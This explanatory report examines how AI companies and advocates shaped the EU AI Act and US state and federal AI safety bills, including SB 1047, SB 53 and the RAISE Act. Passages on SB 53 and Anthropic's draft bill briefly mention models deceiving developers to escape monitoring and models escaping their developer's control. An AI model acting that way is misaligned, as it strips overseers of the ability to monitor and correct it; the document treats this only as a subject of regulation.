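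The US figures cover everything a company lobbies on, so Meta's $5.9 million is not its AI lobbying budget. The filings list bills and topics but not the company's position or any text it handed over. They also omit much of the technical advice companies give. Federal law doesn't count testimony to a committee, comments in a docket or written answers to an official's specific question as lobbying contacts. An engineer who briefs a few offices a year doesn't have to register as a lobbyist either, because the law applies only to employees who spend at least a fifth of their time lobbying for the company. Campaign donations and state lobbying appear in separate records.

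In Brussels, 733 digital industry groups declared spending a combined €151 million a year on lobbying in 2025, up from €113 million two years earlier, according to TechCentral.ie (2025). Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that this pays for about 890 full-time lobbyists, 437 of whom have passes to the European Parliament. LobbyControl's May 2026 figure is €73 million, but it counts only the 23 technology companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each, so it doesn't show a fall in spending. Meta declares more than €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million.

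The organisations declare these EU budgets themselves, in a register that is not legally binding. LobbyControl thinks some large groups declare too little, and it also found 16 budgets that looked implausibly high among the 189 of €1 million or more. Spending also measures effort rather than success, since a company may spend most on the arguments it is losing.

### The AI Act from proposal to deal

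When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, companies first lobbied on the definition of AI and on which systems should count as high-risk. After ChatGPT came out, the debate shifted mainly to the large models behind such products.

Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings about AI in 2023, up to mid-October, and 185 of them were with companies or trade associations. The busiest month was March, when the Parliament's lead negotiators proposed strict duties for systems like ChatGPT. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, senior Commission officials had 97 meetings on AI that year: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. An official who hears from seven company representatives for each campaigner will probably know the companies' objections better than the campaigners', even if each visitor is equally honest.

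Some governments took the companies' side. France hoped that Mistral, a start-up founded in 2023, would become a European rival to OpenAI. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, argued that Parliament's rules would in effect prevent Europe from building its own language models. The US government also suggested edits, including one that outside experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. In November, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of these models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The institutions reached a deal on 8 December.

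#### Data "free of errors and complete"

The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act would have required the data used to train and test high-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". DigitalEurope, a trade association for technology companies, and many other industry groups called this unrealistic, as did legal academics.

The companies were right that it is hard to ensure a data set is complete and free of errors. Researchers led by Curtis Northcutt estimated in 2021 that at least 6 percent of the labels were wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs that engineers had used for a decade to test image recognition. Some data has no agreed correct label. If two radiologists disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour, any label records somebody's judgment. Removing errors can also make a system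 worse. Software that reads handwritten forms, for instance, needs examples of bad handwriting and misspelled names. Nobody can judge whether a data set is complete without knowing what it is for.

The problem was serious because breaking this clause carried the proposal's highest fines, up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, which otherwise applied only to banned uses of AI. But in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law, the Commission had already written that data should be complete "in view of the intended purpose". It had probably meant something reasonable and put those words in the wrong place.

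In December 2022 the Council added "to the best extent possible". Parliament instead wanted to require providers to have "appropriately vetted" the data for errors. The final Act took the Council's phrase, moved the words about the intended purpose into the clause itself and lowered the maximum fine to 3 percent.

This improved the clause, because a provider can now comply with it and the data has to suit the people on whom the provider expects customers to use the system. But it is now harder to tell when a provider has broken it. Suppose a lender finds that 4 percent of the incomes in its data are wrong and that correcting them would cost €200,000. The lender will say that it did what was possible, and an inspector has no figure against which to check that claim. Parliament's version was better in this respect, because an inspector could have asked who checked the data, how large a sample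 they took and how many errors they found. The companies' criticism was correct, but the legislators could have answered it without giving up so much precision.

#### What counts as AI

The Commission's original list of AI techniques covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, and a third category that included "statistical approaches" and methods of search and optimisation. Industry criticised the third category most. Because it included statistical approaches, a spreadsheet that fitted a line through last summer's ice cream sales to predict this summer's would have been an AI system.

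The objection was correct but less important than it sounded. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk uses, so the shopkeeper would have had no duties to meet. A wide definition mattered most where simple software makes important decisions, which can badly hurt people.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* lists the narrower definition among the results of industry lobbying. The group also points to scandals in the Netherlands, the UK and Australia in which algorithms falsely accused thousands of people of benefit fraud. Australia's scheme, Robodebt, mostly worked by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. A student who earned all her money in the summer would appear to have worked while claiming benefits in the winter, and would be told to repay them. This is simple arithmetic, so the final definition would not cover it, and the 2021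 list would have covered it only if read broadly.

The final definition depends on whether a system "infers" how to produce its outputs, which is also hard to pin down. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 suggest that some long-established methods, including logistic regression, can fall outside the definition. Lenders have used logistic regression for decades to turn a few facts about a person into a probability that they will repay. One bank could therefore argue that the Act doesn't apply to its scoring formula, while a competitor that makes nearly the same decisions with a neural network has to comply.

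The new wording excludes the ice cream spreadsheet but is otherwise mostly weaker. It matches the harm less well, is no easier to measure and has no list for the Commission to update. A better change would have kept the narrow definition for the Act in general but covered high-risk uses regardless of technique, since the effect on the applicant is the same however the software works.

#### Duties on general-purpose models

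The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no duties for general-purpose models, so companies had no text on such duties to criticise until later. Microsoft and OpenAI argued that the law should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. They were partly right, because the same model can write a birthday poem or sort job applications, and its developer can't foresee every use. But a small company that builds recruitment software on someone else's model can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, so only the developer can fix a fault in either.

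In March 2023 the European Parliament's lead negotiators proposed to treat systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". He was right, since it would have covered a system that writes birthday poems. By June Parliament had replaced the idea with separate duties for "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to lobbying, which may be true, but the first version was also a bad rule.

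The June text required developers to show, with help from independent experts, that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. In the autumn, companies sent governments requests about these and related duties. The table compares those requests with the Act as adopted.

| Request | From | Did the Act follow it? |
|---|---|---|
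| No separate tier for the most capable models | Google | No. Models with systemic risk have extra duties |
| Duties only for the most capable models | Microsoft | No. Every provider has some duties, though providers of open models have fewer |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta | No. Providers must publish a summary of their training content |
| Transparency rules only for images, audio and video | Microsoft | No. The rules also cover chatbots and generated text |
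| No reference to independent experts | Microsoft | Yes. Providers of the most capable models must test them but may do it themselves |
| No duties for models that are not on the market | Microsoft | Largely. The Act leaves out development work before a model goes on the market |
| "Energy efficiency" in place of "environmental impact" | Microsoft | Largely. Providers document energy use but not water or other effects |

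Companies lost four of the seven requests, including the two largest. *Byte by byte*, published before the deal, warned that negotiators might drop the rules on these models or the whole Act, but they dropped neither.

Some changes improved the rules. No accepted test exists for a model's risk to democracy, but an inspector can check whether a developer ran adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and reported serious incidents. Energy use is also easier to measure than environmental impact, although the narrower term leaves out the water that data centres use for cooling.

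Removing the independent experts only weakened the rules. Microsoft could not plausibly claim that outside testing was impossible, because OpenAI, its close partner, had used more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The question of outside evaluators came up again when experts drafted the Code of Practice.

Google's objection to the top tier was also weak. Google compared the tier to regulating how a manufacturer builds a car when the law should require crash tests, but the negotiators were considering regular outside testing for these models, which is much closer to a crash test.

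Lobbying continued after the Act passed. The Commission held five "reality check" workshops before it proposed the Digital Omnibus, the 2025 package that amended the Act. LobbyControl counted 138 participants, 114 from companies and 9 from civil society. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory claim that the package closely followed the industry's requests. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google, Meta, Microsoft and several trade associations to respond.

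### Workday and the "controlling factor"

Workday sells personnel software, including tools that help employers choose between job applicants. In March 2024 Recorded Future News' *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reported that the company had been giving state legislators a model bill marked confidential. Bills introduced in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington that January and February closely resembled central parts of it.

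The most disputed clause limited the rules to tools specifically developed, marketed or modified to be the "controlling factor" in an important decision, such as whom to hire. It appeared in at least six states' bills with only slight differences. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called it "a loophole that swallows the entire law", because few companies would admit that their software controls a decision. The model bill also let companies assess their own tools without an independent audit, and didn't allow workers to sue.

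Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those where an informed person uses AI but stays accountable for the result. It called impact assessments "tried and tested" and noted that under California's bill, the attorney general and the state's Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance. It also said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island. That can be true even if the text reached those states, because legislators share drafts with each other and a Workday executive had presented the company's ideas to a working group of legislators from many states.

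Two of the legislators spoke openly about the help. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who led the working group, said he considered Workday's ideas after the company sent him its model bill. Clyde Shavers, a Washington state representative, said he worked with Workday and other companies on his bill and that states should avoid conflicting rules. A company that sells the same software in fifty states can't easily follow fifty different definitions, but states that copy a bill also copy any mistakes in it.

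Workday's distinction is sensible in principle, since a law on hiring software shouldn't cover the calendar used to schedule interviews, but the clause draws the line badly. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, the software ranks them and a recruiter reads the top 50. Workday could call the software an aid because a person chooses every hire, but no person read the other 950 applications. Whether the clause applies also depends on what the vendor built and advertised the tool to do, while the harm depends on how the employer uses it. New York City's audit law has a similar weakness.

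A better test would cover any tool whose output can remove an applicant before a person has looked at the application. The employer's records would usually show this. Workday's engineers know what the software records, so they could surely have suggested a similar test, but it would have covered much more of the company's business.

State legislators had other models. Two New York bills from the same period required broader bias audits than New York City's law, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Bills Push AI Worker Bias Guardrails Past NYC Law* (2024). The communications workers' union CWA (2026) still lists the "Workday Bills" as bad legislation in its guide for state campaigns. Derek Mobley is suing Workday, alleging that its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday says the suit has no merit, but a federal court has allowed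 claims to proceed, according to Epstein Becker Green (2026).

### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's outline

Chief executives also propose laws. In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for binding rules under which the government would block or reverse the release of models that fail "high standards of safety" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The company published a matching framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would require independent evaluation and let states keep their powers over subjects such as child safety. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic also wanted existing state rules to stay in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as its own proposal.

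In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing the tests. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the draft put the June framework into legal form and that Congress should adopt these "sensible policies".

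The word "imminent" is the main technical weakness. If evaluators find that a model can guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus, a company's lawyer could argue that the risk isn't imminent because nobody is planning an attack. By the time somebody is planning one, blocking the release would be too late. The evaluators' independence is also limited. Their pay could not depend on a test's result, but the laboratory could hire someone else next time.

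Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Other safety advocates were also angry, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained instead that the draft's compute threshold, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

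*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a new outline published in November, proposes five elements for a law on the most advanced models. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The fourth element is a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to develop the next one. The fifth is control over the pace of development, including a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

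Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the outline was poorly received outside Anthropic. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Karpf (2026) had made a related argument from the other side of politics in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees that a commercial race produces bad results and that government should regulate it. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he doesn't think its chief executive should decide who sets the pace.

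The charge of regulatory capture is premature in one sense, because Congress has not adopted the outline. It is more useful to ask whether the rules would favour Anthropic over its competitors. Assessments and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, so they would be a much heavier burden on a small laboratory if the law covered it. The threshold for coverage is therefore crucial, and Sacks was right to attack it. The waiting period doesn't have the same bias, because if Anthropic is three months ahead of a competitor and both must wait three months, the gap stays the same.

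The waiting period has the same problem as Altman's 2023 licensing idea, because somebody must decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last one. A company could also avoid the wait by releasing several small improvements in a row. Evaluators inside the laboratory would at least see that happening, and Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators voluntarily. A working example of this arrangement would be more useful to Congress than a company's assurance that it is practical.

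### Should lawmakers take companies' advice?

The best argument for company input is that companies know what engineers can build and measure. The data-quality clause is an example, since companies correctly explained why no provider could comply with it. Companies can also show that a requirement is practical by adopting it first. Anthropic published a policy for managing catastrophic risks in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own, and California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish such frameworks. Amodei calls this kind of copying a "Race to the Top" and says that rivals adopt a good practice once recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. His evidence is his own experience of hiring. But a law based on company practice may require only what companies were already willing to do.

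Companies also disagree with each other, so an official who reads more than one company's submission can ask each what is wrong with the others' proposals. In October 2023, for example, Microsoft wanted duties only for the most capable models, while Google wanted no special tier for those models.

The case against relying on companies for technical advice is that they are unreliable judges of what is impossible. Google said that a duty to disclose copyrighted training data would be difficult to implement. In July 2025 the Commission published a template for the training summary, in which providers name their main data collections and, for text scraped from the web, the largest tenth of the domains they used. A developer knows this information or can work it out. Companies also have little reason to offer a better clause that would cost them money, as the Workday case shows.

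An objection to a clause deserves more trust when it comes with new wording that still serves the clause's purpose. The wording "to the best extent possible", for example, left providers with a duty to clean their data. Microsoft, by contrast, proposed removing the independent experts without offering another outside check.

LobbyControl would go much further and put a "firewall" between Big Tech and the officials who write digital rules, like the one the EU already has, at least on paper, for tobacco. This seems too strong. Health officials can measure tar without help from cigarette makers, but officials writing AI rules may need technical help from companies. Academics also spotted the flaw in the data clause, but few of them have trained a model on the scale that the newest laws regulate.

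Publishing the text that companies supply would be an easier remedy. Workday marked its model bill confidential, Anthropic's draft became public only because somebody leaked it, and Corporate Europe Observatory had to use freedom of information requests to see what companies had sent governments. The European Parliament's rapporteurs already have to list the organisations that gave them input, but not what those organisations wrote. If they attached the proposed wording, an engineer at a university or a rival company could flag a phrase like "controlling factor" before six legislatures copied it.

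## State bills in California, New York and Colorado

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that brings the bill to a legislator and campaigns for it. Committee analyses name the sponsors, so the public can at least see which advocacy groups are behind a bill. State legislators need this help because few of their staff can judge a clause about AI. Legislators also copy text from other states, accept amendments from companies and occasionally use a report by experts appointed by the governor. California used all of these sources for two bills on the most advanced models, and left an unusually good record of what each source contributed.

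### SB 1047 and its sponsors

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco and a lawyer by training, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the lobbying arm of a research non-profit), the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy. The Action Fund probably supplied most of the technical content, since the other two don't study AI models. It also drew the most criticism. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the research non-profit, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for safety, and a law requiring audits could have brought the company customers. He gave up his stake that summer.

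Early versions of the bill centred on a "positive safety determination". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), to make one, a developer had to reasonably exclude, before training, the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. The developer also had to allow for changes that outside experts might later make to the model, and certify the conclusion under penalty of perjury.

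Hardly any developer could honestly make this determination for a model larger than all earlier ones, because developers find out what a model can do mainly by testing it after training. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible". But a developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model if it adopted safeguards, such as strong cybersecurity and a written safety protocol. So the determination that the industry had attacked was an exemption from much of the bill. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed removing the exemption, so that every covered developer would have to adopt the safeguards.

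The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A developer can easily do this for a model that runs on its own servers, but cannot do it for copies of an open model that others have already downloaded. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that supporters of open models raised this problem and that an amendment addressed it. By June, the requirement covered only copies that the developer controls. Developers could comply with this version, but it left out downloaded copies, which are the hardest to recall.

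Meta complained that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist", according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter. This was largely true in 2024. The June text required each developer to identify tests sufficient to provide reasonable assurance that its model posed no unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may not have found the right prompt.

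Legislative staff also did some technical work. California had dozens of AI bills in 2024, so the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote a common definition of AI for them. It compared the definitions used by the state's privacy agency, Congress, NIST, the OECD and the EU, then combined NIST's "engineered or machine-based system" with the OECD's idea that an AI system "infers" how to produce its outputs. Nearly the same wording later went into SB 53, the successor to SB 1047. Borrowing from existing definitions was a good use of a small staff, because others had already debated the wording for years. The definition is loose, but that hardly matters in bills that cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

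Staff can still get the basics wrong. Two Assembly analyses from 2025 describe 10²⁶ operations, which is a total, as a number of operations "per second". SB 1047 used both measures. Its rules for large computing clusters began at 10²⁰ operations per second, and a cluster of that size would need about 12 days at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. The mistake never reached the text of either bill that the analyses covered.

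### Anthropic's amendments and the veto

Anthropic asked for major changes to SB 1047 in July 2024. It wanted developers to write their own safety plans and to face liability if a careless plan led to a catastrophe. In August the Assembly's fiscal committee passed the bill with "significant amendments", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Wiener, the bill's author, said the amendments accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, which is about the best evidence of influence available for a state bill.

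The August text removed the threat of prosecution for perjury and the new state office that would have overseen developers, but kept a board to update the bill's thresholds. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, while the June text had required "reasonable assurance" that they would not cause it. The change was sound because courts know how to judge what a careful company would have done, and no developer could give the assurance when the tests for it didn't exist.

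The limit on fines was a worse change because the largest fines would apply only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its safety tests but caused no harm or imminent threat would probably have paid little, even though fining it then might have prevented a later disaster.

Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that SB 1047's benefits likely outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

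In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He had a point, since researchers in 2022 altered a drug-design system to look for toxic molecules, and in six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons. SB 1047 would not have covered such a system. But this is a reason to add specialised models to the bill rather than leave the large ones unregulated.

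He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. That test suits software that screens job applicants but not the harms SB 1047 covered, since someone who asks a chatbot at home for help with a virus is not in a high-risk setting by any ordinary definition.

Newsom's best argument was that the evidence was thin. In an MIT exercise, chatbots took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic viruses to students and advise them on making the viruses, but nobody checked whether a beginner could follow the advice. Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. He added that any framework had to keep pace with the technology, but he didn't mention that the bill let a state body update the bill's compute threshold from 2027.

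### The governor's experts

Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley. Li had published an essay against SB 1047 that August, and Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that had campaigned against the bill, backed her start-up. Choosing a critic probably made the industry readier to accept the group's conclusions, and companies would have found it awkward to dismiss her recommendations.

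The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The report did not endorse or oppose any bill. It mainly argued that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, so the government should make them share that knowledge and let outsiders check it. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about lung cancer, and with energy companies, whose internal research predicted climate damage.

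The group therefore recommended that developers publish how they assess and reduce risk, and that independent evaluators test models. Developers should have to report serious incidents, while users could do so voluntarily. The group suggested that whistleblower protection might also cover good-faith warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. It thought that compute worked best as a first filter, if a law used it at all. It also warned against using company size to decide which developers a law covers, because DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation can build an influential model.

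Wiener used the report to write SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047 as passed (2024) | Expert report (June 2025) | SB 53 as signed (2025) | Likeliest source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers write one before training, take reasonable care and may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish how risks are assessed and reduced | Developers with revenue above $500 million publish a plan and follow it. No ban on release | Report for publication. Companies and bargaining for the revenue line |
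| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No specific recommendation | Nothing | Bargaining |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor | Independent evaluation, though the field is immature | None. Developers describe how they use outside evaluators | Bargaining with opponents |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public may also report | Report for public reporting. No clear source for 15 days |
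| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Consider covering good-faith warnings where nobody broke a law | Only employees who work on safety risks | Report for the kinds of warning. Bargaining for who may give them |

"Bargaining" here means negotiation that left no public record of who asked for what.

### How SB 53 changed between July and September

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) heard the bill on 16 July and explained the source of nearly every amendment it proposed. The amendment most clearly linked to the experts concerns capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer promises to act. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes had quoted safety documents in which Google and OpenAI warned that their models were close to such thresholds. The committee cited those passages and added a duty to publish the thresholds.

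The committee also credited the experts with its audit clause, under which an outside firm would check every year from 2030 whether a developer had followed its own plan. This link is weaker, because the report's case for outside evaluation relied on scale and variety, with thousands of independent people looking for faults in a model. An annual audit by one firm that the developer hires lacks both, and it probably won't find a danger that the developer never thought of.

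The July amendments limited the main duties to developers with more than $100 million in yearly revenue, a figure the committee took from a proposal Anthropic had published nine days earlier. The committee presented the revenue threshold as an answer to the doubts about compute thresholds in the experts' report, although the experts had called thresholds based on company size "generally undesirable" in the same report. The trade associations quoted that passage in their next letter.

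By September Wiener had narrowed SB 53 considerably. A second analysis, by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), lists thirteen changes made "to address opposition concerns". The amended bill dropped the audits and the duty to tell the public whether the developer could shut its models down. It raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. It also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including the outside specialists whom developers hire to attack their models and find weaknesses. Developers would confidentially send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, whereas the July version would have required them to publish the assessments.

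The committee's written account is unusually direct evidence that opponents changed a technical text. It doesn't show which opponent asked for which change, and it doesn't mean that they got what their letters requested. CalChamber and two technology trade associations had argued that the bill should cover risky models whatever the size of the developer, but raising the revenue threshold did the opposite. They had also asked for 60 days to correct violations before any fine. The July version allowed 30 days for the least serious violations, and the September version allowed none.

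Anthropic supported SB 53 and told the committee that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. This limits what the law adds, but Anthropic also argued, plausibly, that a legal duty stops companies from dropping these practices when competition increases.

The new text came out on 5 September and the committee heard it on 11 September, leaving engineers less than a week to point out flaws. One staff member prepared the analysis, which warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

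### What SB 53 gets right and wrong

The worst flaw in SB 53 is its definition of a "critical safety incident", which decides what developers must report. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer could discover that a foreign intelligence service has its best model and have no duty under this clause to tell California until somebody gets hurt. By then the report is of little use, because nobody can take the weights back and the state has lost time it could have used to warn hospitals or power companies.

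Earlier versions handled theft better. SB 1047 covered any theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and the July version of SB 53 covered all unauthorised access to weights. The industry fairly complained that the July wording was too wide, since it would have included an employee who opened the wrong folder. Limiting the clause to theft by outsiders would have fixed this.

The definition of deception is more sensible. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Without this exception, safety researchers would have to report their own successful experiments. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is harder to judge. A model that hides one small error from its developer probably wouldn't qualify, though that may be the best warning the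 developer gets.

SB 53's safety plans have the same weakness as state laws that protect companies for following NIST's framework, because each company sets its own limits. Unlike those laws, SB 53 makes developers publish their plans, so outsiders can criticise a loose limit, and lets the state fine a developer that breaks its own plan. But a developer can change its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, a company might promise extra security for any model that can help a biology student make a dangerous virus. If its next model could do this, the company could raise the limit to "a student with no laboratory experience", publish its reasons and legally release the model without the extra security.

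Fines are unlikely to stop this. The smallest company that the main duties cover has annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for a violation. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $100 million on computing could have been fined $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a later one.

The revenue threshold leaves the same gap as the FRONTIER Act's tiers. Safe Superintelligence, started by one of OpenAI's founders, had raised billions of dollars before it sold anything. If a laboratory like that trained and released a frontier model, it would have to publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not whether anyone had tested its ability to help with weapons.

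The legislature also dropped most of the means of keeping the law current. Under SB 1047, a state board could have changed the compute threshold by regulation, and the July version of SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power. As signed, SB 53 only requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions each year, and the legislature must pass another bill to adopt them. The experts had advised the state to make sure it could replace the measures used for thresholds as well as the numbers. The department may recommend replacing a measure but can't do so itself.

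SB 53 took effect in January 2026. There is little public evidence yet on how it works, because the department's first recommendations and the emergency office's first summary of incidents are not due until 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). California had dropped that requirement. Congress could still override these laws. The federal draft of June 2026 included a three-year ban on state rules about AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), though the FRONTIER Act that followed was narrower.

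### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member who introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, has a master's degree in computer science and used to work for the data company Palantir. The bill's first version required safety plans, yearly outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours and protection for whistleblowers, much as SB 1047 had.

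His background may explain why the RAISE Act as passed covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, a clause that the California bills lacked. In distillation, engineers train a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one, and the cheap model picks up much of the expensive one's ability. A law that set its threshold only by the number of operations used in training would not cover the cheap model.

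Bores and his Senate co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, dropped the audits and the whistleblower clauses before the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. California's staff seem to have missed this. In a July analysis that links to an earlier version of the New York text, they called the audits "arguably the most significant difference" from SB 53 and cited the New York bill's passage as a reason to add audits in California. California added an audit clause partly because of the deleted New York one, and removed it two months later.

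The version that passed was still tougher than SB 53. It banned developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Like SB 1047's ban, this one depended on a risk that nobody can yet measure reliably. But it let the attorney general act against a company that faithfully followed a bad plan.

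Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after the legislature's leaders had agreed to amend it. New York governors often sign bills on condition that the legislature passes agreed changes early the next year, and the public sees those changes only after the main vote. The amendments replaced much of the act's text with wording close to SB 53's. They removed the ban on release, changed the threshold for large developers to $500 million in revenue and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and set up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

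The companies had asked for a single standard, and California and New York now have nearly the same one, including the revenue threshold that California's experts had advised against. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will probably become the norm in both states, since a developer that has prepared a report for New York has no reason to wait another twelve days to send it to California.

The act takes full effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers have been able to register since November, as PYMNTS's *New York’s AI Safety Law Puts Banks’ Vendor Plans to the Test* (2026) expected, and must do so by then. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated team on 17 November. California's law relies on an emergency office and a technology department with other duties, so New York may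 be the first state to employ people whose main job is to read these documents.

### Colorado's act on high-risk systems

Colorado's 2024 act addressed a different problem, discrimination by decision-making software. Lawyers widely considered it the first comprehensive AI law in the United States, according to Foley & Lardner (2024). The text came largely from James Maroney's working group of legislators from many states. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that receives money from many technology companies, organised the group's meetings, where legislators heard from academics, companies and campaigners and compared drafts.

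This gave Colorado's small legislature expert advice at little cost, along with a draft that other states were also considering. But legislators who agree in a group's meetings may still fail to win agreement in their own states. Connecticut's version failed in 2024 when its governor threatened a veto, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025. Texas started from a similar draft and cut most of it. Only Colorado enacted the approach more or less whole, and on the day its governor, Jared Polis, signed the act, he asked the legislature to improve it.

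The act covered a system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, meaning it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. This was a much better test than the "controlling factor" in Workday's model bill, because it would clearly have covered the ranking software that could escape Workday's clause. Companies that built or used systems covered by the act had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Companies that used them also had to assess each system's impact every year, tell people about the system, explain an unfavourable decision and offer an appeal to a human where feasible.

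Companies said they could not meet these duties, and on discrimination they were partly right. A car finance company, for example, would have had to watch for worse results among Black applicants, but federal law generally bars lenders from asking about race except on mortgage applications. It would have had to estimate each applicant's race from surname and address, a method that regulators have used but that is often wrong for individuals. Companies selling screening software to employers had an even harder task, because the size of a disparity can depend on the cut-off, which each employer sets for itself.

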